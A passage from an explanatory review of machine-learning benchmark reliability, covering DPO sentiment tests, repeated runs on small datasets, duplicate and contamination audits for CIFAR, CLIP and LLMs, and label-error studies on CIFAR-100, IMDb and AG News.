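4. DPO trained the model to make the preferred texts more likely and the others less likely.

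For an opening x, a preferred continuation w and a rejected one l, DPO minimises

−log σ( β log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)] )

Here π is the probability the model gives to a continuation, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. As in the word-vector model of 2011, σ converts a number into a probability. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the model then doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to 0.626.

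A model could get a high score from the classifier by writing "wonderful" over and over, so the researchers also measured how far its output had drifted from that of the original model, and compared methods at equal drift. DPO produced the most positive text at every level of drift. It outperformed even reinforcement learning, an older method, which had direct access to the classifier's scores.

Film reviews suit this test because a program can score the result. For most uses of a language model, researchers need people or another large model to compare answers, and their judgments differ. With sentiment, researchers know exactly what the training was supposed to achieve. The goal is narrow, however, and success at producing positive film reviews is weak evidence that a method makes a model more truthful or helpful.

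### Whether small experiments hold at larger scale

The best argument for small datasets is that researchers can repeat an experiment often enough to rule out luck. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, gives an example. Suppose a new setting raises average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.02 percentage points, or two test photographs, while scores typically vary by 0.14 points from one run to the next. The number of runs needed to confirm the improvement at the usual 5% level is about

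N = (1.645 × 0.14 / 0.02)² ≈ 133

This takes 11.1 hours at five minutes per run, but 7.3 minutes with Jordan's training method. The formula assumes that the old setting's average score is already known. If it isn't, the old and new settings each need about 265 runs, which take half an hour in total with Jordan's method. One study of how individual training examples affect predictions used three million trained networks, far more than anyone could train at the size of a modern language model.

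Repetition can overturn accepted practice. In unlearning research, it is common to train one model and run the unlearning method on it several times with different seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 models for each of their image tests, which used CIFAR-100 and its 20 superclasses, and ran unlearning ten times on each model. The variance of the average result is

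(σ²ₜ + σ²ᵤ / J) / I

where I is the number of trained models, J is the number of unlearning runs on each, σ²ₜ is the variance between models and σ²ᵤ is the variance between unlearning runs on the same model. More unlearning runs shrink only the second part.

With UNSIR, a method that damages the model's memory of a class with artificial noise and then repairs the rest, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged about 38.6 between models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. One model with ten unlearning runs therefore gives a typical error of 6.4 percentage points, while ten models with one run each give 2.5 points. Training a model took Lanyon and colleagues about 16 minutes on average, so 75 models needed some 20 hours. At the eight hours per model that *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* reports for ImageNet, 75 models would take 25 days.

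Small datasets also let groups without a large computing budget take part and repeat their experiments. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) notes that repeated runs are feasible in an academic laboratory, but recommends them only as a future extension of its own work. Lanyon and colleagues found that training a single model is the norm in their field.

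The case against small datasets is that they can lead researchers to reject a method that would do better with more data. Character networks, for example, did worse than word counts on AG News but better on the largest Amazon dataset.

Some questions can't be tested on a dataset as small as CIFAR-100. *Erase at the Core* (2026) tested whether unlearning removes information from deep inside a network, partly by checking how useful the network's internal features still were for other image tasks. This check worked for models trained on ImageNet. Models trained on CIFAR-100 scored below about 5% on the other tasks even before unlearning, which is close to guessing, so the researchers left the comparison out.

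Jordan tested whether a finding from CIFAR-10 also holds on ImageNet. Image classifiers usually train on randomly mirrored photographs. This means that half of the photographs appear the same way round in two consecutive passes through the training set, so the model sees only three quarters of the possible views. Jordan instead mirrored each photograph on every other pass. This improved accuracy in all 24 CIFAR-10 set-ups, with 400 runs for each. In one set-up, the error rate after 20 passes was 6.13%, compared with 6.26% for random mirroring, which would have needed about 25 passes to reach the same result.

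The benefit of alternation carried over to ImageNet when training used only light augmentation besides mirroring, and it disappeared in set-ups where mirroring itself did not help. This is encouraging, but alternation works by avoiding repeated views, and there is little reason for that to depend on image size. The performance of character networks depended on the amount of data, so AG News was a much poorer guide for them.

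Lanyon and colleagues also checked their conclusion on a language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and again found that results depended on which trained model they started from. Preparing each new copy took only about ten minutes because they fine-tuned an existing model instead of repeating its pretraining. Their result therefore covers variation from fine-tuning. Checking for variation from pretraining would mean training the model from scratch many times, which is practical for a CIFAR-100 classifier but not for the largest language models.

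## Test examples that also appear in the training data

Barz and Denzler checked both CIFAR datasets for duplicates and found that about one in ten CIFAR-100 test photographs has one, usually in the training set. Small datasets make it easy to repeat an experiment many times, but repetition does not help if the model is tested on photographs it has already learned from.

Krizhevsky's check for duplicate images compared pixel values, so it could miss a shifted, stretched or recoloured copy. Such copies matter because data augmentation alters the training images in similar ways. If a test image is a slightly shifted training image, the network may have been trained on almost exactly that image, along with its label.

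### How the audit worked

Barz and Denzler searched each dataset in four steps:

1. They trained a small convolutional network on the training set, with augmentation, so that it would give similar features to different versions of one photograph. Features are the numbers that a late layer of the network computes from a picture.
2. They computed the features of every training and test photograph and scaled each list of numbers to length 1.
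3. For each test photograph, they found the training photograph with the closest features. For two scaled lists u and v, the squared distance is 2 − 2u·v, which is zero when the lists are identical.
4. Barz looked through the pairs, starting with the closest, and sorted them into four categories. He stopped once he had judged 20 pairs in a row to be different pictures.

The categories were:

- **Exact duplicate:** almost all pixels are about the same.
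- **Near-duplicate:** both pictures come from the same camera shot, but someone has processed them differently, for example by changing the colours or the scale.
- **Very similar:** the pictures come from different shots, but the difference shows only at second glance.
- **Different:** everything else.

The first three categories count as duplicates, and most of the pairs were near-duplicates. Barz and Denzler also searched for duplicates within the test set. If a test photograph appears twice, a model that gets one copy right will probably get the other right too, so the second copy adds little information.

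| Duplicates found | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Between test set and training set | 286 | 891 |
| Within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Total as a share of the test set | 3.25% | about 10% |

Barz and Denzler suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its classes are narrower. It is easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 different pictures of maple trees. The number of duplicates also varies a lot between CIFAR-100 classes. Among the 100 test photographs in each class, cockroaches had 33 duplicates and oranges had 29, while bowls, buses and forests had none.

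These counts depend on one person's judgements of what is "very similar", which no second annotator checked. The CIFAR-10.1 paper puts the share of duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set at 8%, more than twice the share found here.

### Scores without the duplicates

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in both test sets with new pictures from Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR, for "fair CIFAR". Before accepting a new picture, they compared it with its three closest neighbours in the existing data to make sure it was not another duplicate. They left the training sets unchanged, so anyone with a trained CIFAR model can test it on ciFAIR without retraining.

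They then trained six network designs and tested each on both versions. The table shows the error rates for CIFAR-100:

| Network | Original test set | ciFAIR-100 | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 27.82% | 31.34% | 3.52 |
| ResNet-110 | 26.05% | 29.24% | 3.19 |
| Wide residual network | 18.95% | 21.48% | 2.53 |
| DenseNet | 18.62% | 21.02% | 2.40 |
| ResNeXt | 18.38% | 20.84% | 2.46 |
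| PyramidNet | 17.05% | 19.38% | 2.33 |

The error rate on CIFAR-100 rose by an average of 2.73 percentage points, compared with 0.41 points on CIFAR-10. The 9% to 14% that the paper's abstract describes as a drop in accuracy is the relative increase in the error rate. PyramidNet's accuracy, for example, fell only from 82.95% to 80.62%.

The order of the six networks stayed the same, so memorising duplicates does not explain why the newer designs did better. Some of the gaps are too small to rank the networks reliably, though. DenseNet and ResNeXt are only 0.18 points apart on ciFAIR-100, so chance could have reversed their order. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet and the wide residual network did change places, but they had been only one test photograph apart.

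Barz and Denzler also raise a concern that this comparison can't resolve. All six designs are large enough to memorise the whole training set. A smaller network that classified new images equally well but memorised fewer training images would have scored lower on CIFAR-100, and its designers might never have published it.

ResNet-110 shows how much the duplicates contributed. An error rate of 26.05% means 2,605 mistakes on the 10,000 original test photographs. On the 891 with a duplicate in the training set, the error rate was only 2.9%, or about 26 mistakes. The other 2,579 mistakes fall on the remaining 9,109 photographs:

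2,579 / 9,109 ≈ 28.3%

If ResNet-110 gets 28.3% of the unchanged photographs wrong, removing the duplicates accounts for about 2.3 points of the 3.2-point increase that brings its error rate to 29.24% on ciFAIR-100. The other 0.9 points probably arise because the replacement pictures are harder than average. The network must get about 38% of the 995 new pictures wrong to reach its ciFAIR score. They may be harder because Barz and Denzler rejected candidates that closely resembled existing pictures, and those candidates would have been the easiest to classify.

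Even the 2.3 points may overstate the effect of memorisation. The calculation assumes that the duplicated photographs are as hard to classify as the others, but a picture that many websites reuse may be unusually clear, so that a network would classify it correctly even without having seen it in training.

More accurate models have less to gain from duplicates. The fine-tuned EfficientNet-L2 that holds the published record makes 392 mistakes on the original test set, an error rate of 3.9%. Even if none of those mistakes were on the 891 duplicates, its error rate on the other photographs would be 4.3%. Duplicates can therefore have raised its accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which is more than the 0.15 points that SAM added to the record.

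The corrected test sets still contain some duplicates. Christin Whitton's poster *Watertight Data Splits* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports at least 192 more in ciFAIR-10 and 32 more in ciFAIR-100. Whitton used several measures of similarity, including one that compares brightness, contrast and structure, and found that none caught every duplicate. Barz and Denzler could have missed some pairs because they compared each test photograph only with the nearest training photograph and stopped once the photographs in 20 pairs in a row were different. The additional duplicates are only about 0.3% of the ciFAIR-100 test set, so they should hardly affect its scores. They matter more for CIFAR-10, where they increase the original count of 286 duplicates by two thirds.

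### Test photographs in pretraining data

Researchers can inspect every picture in CIFAR's own training set, but test examples may also appear in pretraining collections, many of which are private. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes between input contamination, where the pretraining data contain a test example without its label, and input-and-label contamination, where they contain both. Input-and-label contamination is generally worse because the model can memorise the answer. But even a model that has seen both may not score higher, since it may have forgotten them or may have been able to classify the example anyway.

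OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with text from the internet. Removing all test pictures beforehand would have required knowing every dataset on which anyone might later test the model. The researchers instead measured the overlap after training, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes:

1. For each of 35 datasets, a program searched the training data for near-copies of the test pictures.
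2. The researchers inspected the closest matches and chose a similarity threshold for that dataset.
3. They put the test pictures above the threshold in a group called Overlap and the rest in a group called Clean.
4. They measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on Overlap, on Clean and on the whole test set, called All. The difference between All and Clean was their estimate of how much the overlap had raised the score.

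If s is the share of test pictures in Overlap, the difference is

All − Clean = s × (Overlap − Clean)

For example, if 5% of the test pictures also appear in the training data and CLIP is 10 points more accurate on them than on the rest, the overlap raises the total score by only half a point.

The median overlap was 2.2%, and the program detected none in nine datasets. The overlap changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a collection of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap.

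*Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) concludes from this analysis that 5% of CIFAR-100 overlaps with CLIP's training data and that this improves CLIP's accuracy. No dataset gained more than 0.6 points, so the improvement must have been small. The 5% may also be too high, because the CLIP researchers noticed that many of the CIFAR-100 matches were wrong. Different small objects, "such as birds or planes", look alike at such a low resolution. CIFAR-100 has no class for birds or planes, so this remark may describe CIFAR-10.

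Country211, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap with CLIP's training data. The training data contained 21.5% of the test photographs, but this raised CLIP's accuracy by only 0.2 points. The researchers found that the accompanying text often did not mention the location, so training on the same photographs may not help a model identify it.

The CLIP researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. They could not check how many copies the program had missed among 400 million pictures. The Overlap and Clean groups may also differ in difficulty, which would hide or exaggerate the effect of training on a picture. In one video dataset, many of the supposed duplicates were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on Overlap was 20% lower than on Clean. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) describes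 the analysis as not rigorous for this reason.

### How much pretraining overlap changes CIFAR-100 scores

Two studies directly measured how this overlap affects the accuracy of fine-tuned models on CIFAR-100. Kornblith and colleagues tested NASNet Large, and *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) tested BiT-L, which it introduced. Both compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy after removing the photographs that also occur in the pretraining data. The table combines their results.

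| Model | Pretraining data | Duplicates in the test set | Full test set | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet Large | ImageNet | 229 | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 136 | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| BiT | ImageNet-21K | 890 | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| BiT | JFT-300M | 491 | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The models did better on the duplicates, but the differences are small. NASNet Large correctly classified 219 of the 229 duplicates (95.63%). It would have got about 200 right at its accuracy on the other photographs. The extra 19 correct answers add 0.19 percentage points to its accuracy on the test set of 10,000.

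ResNet-110 gained far more from a similar number of duplicates than the BiT model pretrained on ImageNet-21K did, probably for two reasons. ResNet-110 had trained on the duplicates with their CIFAR-100 labels, while BiT's pretraining used other labels. It was also much less accurate on the remaining photographs, so it would have misclassified more of the duplicates if it had not memorised them.

The BiT researchers also trained a model after removing the duplicates, fewer than 50,000 pictures, from JFT-300M. It scored 93.51%, compared with 93.6% for the model trained on the full collection. *LiT* (2021) reports a similar result for a method that trains a text model to match an already trained image model. Zero-shot scores changed little when the researchers removed duplicates from the captioned pictures. But they had already removed duplicates from the image model's pretraining data, so the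 experiment tested only the effect of duplicates in the second stage of training.

The counts are uncertain. Kornblith and colleagues found 229 CIFAR-100 test photographs in ImageNet, and the BiT researchers found 136. A loose matching threshold includes pictures that only look alike, while a strict one misses altered copies. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) removed about 60,000 duplicates of CIFAR-100 test pictures from Tiny Images before training on it. It criticises a procedure that removed far more, 13.5 million of the collection's 79.3 million pictures.

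In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) dispute the view that overlap hardly matters, pointing out that most studies supporting it come from the models' developers. They found up to 10% overlap in the seven image datasets they examined, which did not include CIFAR, and it had a pronounced effect on the results of several tasks. Overlap usually raised scores, but sometimes lowered them when a repeated image was labelled differently in the training and test sets.

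Their counts are probably too low, because they chose strict thresholds to avoid false matches. In a trial with deliberately altered copies, such as cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures, they detected only 16% even with the looser of their two thresholds. If the Clean group in a study like CLIP's contains many missed duplicates, its accuracy is too high and the effect of the overlap looks smaller than it is.

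Rare overlap can have a negligible effect on scores. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) checked 25,417 test pictures from a different task, matching pictures with long descriptions. A program flagged 1,195 possible pairs, but manual inspection confirmed 15 overlapping pictures. Removing them changed each of three models' average scores by at most 0.02 points.

### Searching for test texts

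Text datasets can contain repeated items too, as in the data behind some of the results for the gzip classifier. With language models, the greater concern is pretraining, because film reviews and news items are on the open web. If the pretraining text is public, researchers can search it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes strings of 50 characters from a test item, starting at each word in turn, and calculates

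η = strings found in the pretraining text / all strings

An item is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and "dirty" if it is 80% or more. For example, if an AG News item gives 30 strings and 12 of them occur in the pretraining text, η is 40% and the item is suspicious.

This method misses reworded copies. If a copy has a different word every 40 characters or so, none of the 50-character strings will match. On AG News it could also raise false alarms, because many news sites print the same agency reports. If a match came from one of those sites rather than from a copy of the dataset, the model would have seen the text but perhaps not the label. The stray codes in AG News could help tell the two apart, since a string that contains "#39;" is less likely to come from an ordinary news page.

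### Asking a model to complete a test item

The developers of many leading models don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in the models' output. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the beginning of an item, its label, and the names of the dataset and the split (training or test). They asked the model to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset, and called this prompt a guided instruction. For comparison, they used a general instruction that asked for a continuation without naming the dataset.

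"Time Travel in LLMs" tested ten random items from each split and flagged the split if the model reproduced the ending of at least one item exactly or of at least two almost exactly. Two human experts judged the matches, and so did GPT-4, using examples of the experts' decisions.

| Model | AG News training set | AG News test set | IMDb training set | IMDb test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
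| GPT-3.5 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

Golchin and Surdeanu measured how much of the real ending GPT-4 reproduced, using a score based on the longest sequence of words that its ending and the real one shared in the same order. On the AG News test set, the score rose from 0.16 with the general instruction to 0.37 with the guided one, which names the dataset. On the IMDb test set, it was 0.16 with both. The increase on AG News suggests that GPT-4 had seen the items as part of the dataset and not only on news sites.

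To check the method, GPT-3.5 was trained on some AG News training items, and it then reproduced at least one of them exactly. This shows that the test can detect contamination, but a split that passes may still be contaminated because ten items is a small sample. If a model can complete 3% of a test set, the chance that it completes none of ten random items is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The negative result for the IMDb test set is therefore weak evidence that the set is uncontaminated, especially since the training and test reviews come in the same download.

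A model can also be unable or refuse to reproduce a text it has memorized. Golchin and Surdeanu found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 often declined to complete items, apparently because OpenAI had added safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text.

### Asking a model to recognise a test item

To get around these problems, *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023, revised 2025) turns the task into a multiple-choice question. The model receives the original item and three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms. It has to pick the original or choose a fifth option, "none of the provided options".

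Models tend to choose some positions in a list of answer options more often than others, whatever the content. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore first gave each model a quiz in which none of the options was the original text. On 100 AG News training items, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times and "none" 71 times. The researchers then put the originals only in positions that the model had rarely chosen. With the original in position B, GPT-4 chose B for 88 of the 100 items.

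The highest share of correct answers is their upper estimate of contamination. For the lower estimate, they correct for guessing:

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Here p is the share of correct answers, and q is how often the model chose the same position when the original was absent. On the IMDb test set, GPT-3.5 picked the original 55% of the time. The published lower estimate implies that q was 16%, so κ is 0.39/0.84, or 46%.

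The table compares the estimates for 100 items from each test set with what the completion method found on the same datasets:

| Model | IMDb, quiz | IMDb, completion | AG News, quiz | AG News, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0% | 91% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46–55% | 0% | 80–82% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 4–14% | 0% | 17–23% | 0% |

The quiz could give false alarms if a model picked the original simply because it sounded more natural than the reworded versions. To test this, Golchin and Surdeanu used two datasets from 2023 that were too new to be in the training data of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. The models picked at most 5% of the originals. After training on the items, they picked 70% to 87%. These results are good evidence that the quiz measures familiarity, though models may retain items from recent fine-tuning better than items from pretraining.

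The percentages are still hard to verify for GPT-4. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the quiz gave a contamination estimate of about 56%, while OpenAI had reported about 25% from its own search of the training data. Golchin and Surdeanu attribute the gap to OpenAI's search method, which looked for a few short strings. Nobody else can tell which figure is closer without access to the data. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a general problem with closed models. If nobody knows which datasets a model has seen, nobody can tell how well a test separates contaminated datasets from clean ones.

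The quiz's results also depend on the quality of the reworded options. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used an early form of the quiz in several languages and got very different results for the same dataset, possibly because the models wrote poor rewordings in some languages.

### Remembering a text without its label

Both methods test whether a model has memorized an item's text, not its label. The completion test includes the label in the prompt, and the quiz uses the same label for all four versions of the item, so the label can't help the model choose between them. Golchin and Surdeanu assume that a model trained on an item was also trained on its label, but this depends on the item's source. A copy of the dataset normally includes the labels. A review on IMDb's website usually appears with its star rating, which indicates the label. A news report on another site may not show a category, or may show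 a different one from AG News.

Scores on AG News suggest that recognising the text of a test item does not help a model much in classifying it. GPT-4 recognised 91% of the test items in the quiz, but its successor GPT-4o classified only 88.00% correctly in Valdes Gonzalez's zero-shot test. The comparison is indirect because nobody gave GPT-4o the quiz. Still, if GPT-4o had memorised and used the labels of nine in ten items, it should have scored above 90%.

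The same comparison is less informative on the IMDb reviews. GPT-4o's higher score could reflect memorised ratings, but the fine-tuned RoBERTa came within about 1.3 points of it. A more direct test would compare a model's accuracy on the reviews it recognises with its accuracy on those it does not, as the CLIP researchers did with pictures. But the two groups might differ in difficulty, since a model may be more likely to remember short or widely copied reviews.

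## Wrong and disputed labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the labels of ten widely used datasets, including CIFAR-100 and the IMDb reviews. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten datasets. AG News was not among them, but people relabeled 50,000 of its training items in a later project.

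### How the audit worked

Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so Northcutt and colleagues used a method called confident learning to pick out suspicious ones first:

1. They trained a model on the training set, then fine-tuned it on part of the test set and predicted the rest. They rotated the parts until every test example had a prediction from a model that had not trained on its label. For CIFAR-100 they used VGG, a convolutional network, and for the IMDb reviews fastText.
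2. For each class, they averaged the probability that the model gave to that class over the examples with that label, and used the average as a threshold. Suppose photographs labelled "willow" have an average willow probability of 60%. A photograph labelled "oak" with a willow probability of 70% then counts as a likely willow.
3. From these counts they estimated how many labels in the test set were wrong. They flagged that many examples, starting with those where the recorded label's probability was furthest below that of the best alternative.
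4. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each flagged example independently. For a photograph, they saw clear examples of the recorded class and of the model's suggestion, and chose one of the two, both or neither.
5. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers upheld it.

The workers earned $7.20 an hour, based on an estimated five seconds per picture. The human checks for all ten datasets cost $1,623.

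| Result | CIFAR-100 | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 2,235 | 1,310 |
| Label upheld | 1,650 | 585 |
| Label not upheld | 585 (5.85% of the test set) | 725 (2.90%) |
| – majority for the suggested label | 318 | 173 |
| – majority for both labels | 20 | – |
| – majority for neither label | 37 | – |
| – no majority | 210 | 552 |

The rule in step 5 counts a label as an error even when the workers could not agree on a better one. If two workers call a review positive, two call it neutral and one calls it negative, its "positive" label counts as an error. Most IMDb errors are of this kind. Only 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the test set, had a majority for the opposite label. On CIFAR-100, workers agreed on a correction for 3.2% of the test set.

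### How reliable the workers were

When Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) followed the audit's procedure in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, they found that some workers cheated. These workers spent too little time to have read the reviews, and often disagreed with both experts and other workers. The researchers added safeguards and had the same 1,310 IMDb reviews judged again. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.131 to 0.464.

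| Verdict on the 1,310 reviews | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Label upheld | 585 | 769 |
| Agreed correction | 173 | 183 |
| No majority | 552 | 358 |

The number of rejected labels fell from 725 to 541, or 2.2% of the test set. The new workers confirmed only 105 of the 173 corrections agreed on in the first check.

Some labels are clearly wrong. One IMDb review labelled positive calls the film "such a disappointment" and its content "pretty horrible". Another, labelled negative, ends with "Definitely would recommend."

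Honest workers can also make mistakes. One ImageNet picture labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, but the workers chose the model's suggestion, "scorpion", which is also wrong. Northcutt and colleagues reviewed a sample of flagged ImageNet pictures themselves, spending 67 seconds on each instead of five. They accepted the suggested label for 17.7% of the pictures, compared with 24.7% for the workers.

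### Errors that the audit missed

The workers saw only flagged examples, so the audit could not count errors in the rest. To estimate how many it had missed, Northcutt and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, one from each class. They found a problem with 16% of those labels, which raised their estimate of the error rate for the whole test set from 6% to about 20%.

Only 3.2% of the unflagged ImageNet sample had a clear correction, so the 20% figure does not measure how many labels are plainly wrong. More than half of the problems in the sample were pictures that fitted both labels. Nobody in the audit reviewed unflagged examples from CIFAR-100. If 3.2% of its 7,765 unflagged photographs also had a clear correction, that would add about 250 to the 318 already found.

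The evidence for the IMDb reviews is more direct. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model and ranked the test reviews by how low a probability it assigned to their labels. Workers checked as many of the top-ranked reviews as the audit had flagged and rejected 68% of the labels, or roughly 900 reviews (3.6% of the test set). The rejection rate for the audit's own list was 41%.

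Labeling errors that confuse similar classes are especially hard to find automatically. Li, Fan and colleagues studied this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) using CIFAR-100N, a set of new human labels for CIFAR-100's training photographs. About 40% of these labels differ from the official ones, and 35% of those that differ name another class in the same superclass.

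A network that trains for long enough learns wrong labels too, after which its predictions no longer reveal them. Li and colleagues therefore look at the gradient g, which describes how each of the network's weights would have to change to fit an example better. They turn it into a pattern that does not depend on its overall size:

q = |g| / Σ|g|

One method compares an example's pattern with the average pattern of each class, then recalculates the pattern with the closest other class as the label. If the new pattern fits better, the method flags the original label. On CIFAR-100N, 96% of the flagged labels differed from the official ones, but the method found only 28% of the differences within a superclass and 54% of those between superclasses.

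These tests assume the official labels are correct, which is doubtful. Confident learning flagged 4.6% of the training photographs with official labels, and Li and colleagues count all of these as false alarms. Since workers rejected 5.85% of the labels in the test set, some of the flagged labels were probably wrong.

The 40% figure is not an error rate for CIFAR-100 either. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced the new labels, notes that some photographs fit more than one class. The students who checked the official labels also knew which class to expect, so the number of disputed labels depends heavily on what people are asked.

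### Effect on rankings

Northcutt and colleagues tested whether label errors affect model rankings, using 34 pretrained models on ImageNet and 13 on CIFAR-10. The rankings stayed largely the same when they corrected the labels that had an agreed replacement and removed the other disputed examples.

The results were very different on the 1,428 ImageNet pictures with an agreed correction:

| Model | Matches the original label | Matches the corrected label |
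|---|---|---|
| NASNet Large | 19.61% (1st of 34) | 66.32% (29th) |
| ResNet-18 | 6.51% (34th) | 82.42% (1st) |

NASNet, the larger network, reproduced about 280 of the wrong labels and ResNet-18 about 93. This gave NASNet an advantage of less than 0.4 percentage points on the full set of 50,000 pictures, too little to change the ranking much.

The advantage would matter more if wrong labels were more common. Suppose that, judged by the corrected labels, one model is right on 95% of the correctly labelled examples and 40% of the mislabelled ones, and another is right on 94% and 60%. The first model is more accurate overall if mislabelled examples make up less than 4.8% of the data. Above that, the second is more accurate, but a test with the original labels may still favour the first.

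Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled examples at random to raise the share of mislabelled ones. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels when the share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to 9%. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 when that share rose by five percentage points.

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" suggests that large models learn systematic labelling mistakes more readily than small ones. The evidence for this is weaker than the rankings make it look. The CIFAR-10 result rests on 18 photographs, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got seven. The model that flagged the pictures also suggested the corrected labels. It was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a VGG for CIFAR-10, so similar models might agree with those labels more often. Chong and colleagues warn against cleaning benchmarks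 with a model for this reason. Size also cannot be the only factor, because one published version of ResNet-50 came second on the corrected pictures and another came 28th.

### People against models on AG News

*NoisyAG-News* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses 50,000 AG News training items, 12,500 from each class. Sixty non-experts relabelled them in three groups of 20. Each group labelled the whole collection, so every item received three new labels.

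| Labels compared with the official ones | Share that match |
|---|---|
| One group's labels | 77–79% |
| Majority vote of the three groups | about 80% |
| All three labels | about 62% |
| At least one of the three labels | about 90% |
| Predictions of five fine-tuned models | 93.4–93.9% |

The models' figures are for the official test set, after training on official labels. The groups agreed with one another on 79% of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

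κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, about 25% for four equally common topics. Kappa is therefore 0.54/0.75, or 0.72. In a trial run with 4,000 items, agreement was slightly higher and kappa was 0.75.

Random slips by careless annotators, the simplest explanation for the gap between people and models, do not fit the data. If each of the three groups had slipped independently on about 22.5% of the items, all three would have missed the official label on only 1.1% of them, but they missed it on about 10%.

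A training experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this. Models trained on the majority labels, about 20% of which differ from the official ones, scored 85.8% to 86.9% on the official test set. Models trained on the official labels with 20% changed at random scored 92.4% to 93.4%. Random mistakes largely cancel out in training, but the annotators' choices followed patterns that the models learned.

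Overlapping topics explain much of the pattern. The annotators usually recognised sport, but they often put business news under World, and science and technology news under World or Business. They also applied the categories differently from one another. In samples of about 125 items each, one annotator matched the official label for 92.8% of Business items but only 25% of Sci/Tech items, while another matched it for 29.4% and 70%. The samples are small, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

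The models may also have learned how particular news feeds categorized their stories. Rubrix's *Find label errors with cleanlab*, a tutorial for a data-labelling tool, applied confident learning to the AG News test set with a naive Bayes classifier. This flagged about 600 items, or 8%. Nobody checked the whole list, but according to Rubrix, the top candidates are clear errors and the later ones are more ambiguous.

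Of the first 30 items on that list, 23 are sports or business stories labelled "World", including a baseball result and several stock market reports. Twenty of the 23 break off with three dots. A feed of general headlines probably shortened its stories this way, and the search engine filed them all under World. A model that learned to associate the three dots with "World" would be marked correct on such items, while a person who labelled the baseball result "Sports" would be marked wrong.

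Filing habits cannot explain the whole gap, though. In Valdes Gonzalez's zero-shot test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 88% and 91%, above the annotators' 80%. Unless these models had memorised the labels, someone who knows the subjects well should be able to match the official topic more often than the annotators did. Filing habits are a more likely explanation for the further three to seven points by which fine-tuned RoBERTa led these models.

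### What wrong labels do to the ceiling

If a share e of the test labels is wrong, a model's score is

score = (1 − e) × a + e × r

where a is the share of correctly labelled examples that it gets right, and r is the share of wrong labels that it reproduces. A perfect reader gets every correctly labelled example right and reproduces no wrong labels, so its score is 1 − e. A model can score higher than that only by repeating some of the mistakes.

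On CIFAR-100, the 318 agreed corrections limit a perfect classifier to about 96.8%. The highest score that Codesota lists, an unverified 97.15%, means 285 mistakes, so that model must have reproduced at least 33 of the wrong labels if the workers' corrections are right. The published record of 96.08% means 392 mistakes. That model probably reproduced some of the wrong labels too, because otherwise it would have made only 74 mistakes on the other 9,682 photographs, which include 267 disputed ones. If another 250 of the unflagged photographs are clearly mislabelled, a perfect classifier would score about 94.3%, nearly two points below the published record.

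Models can reproduce wrong labels when the same mistake recurs in the training set. This is plausible for CIFAR-100, where the same search terms and student labellers produced the training and test sets, and for AG News, where both sets come from the same feeds. It is less plausible for IMDb when a reviewer accidentally clicks one star instead of ten, because a model couldn't predict that mistake from the text.

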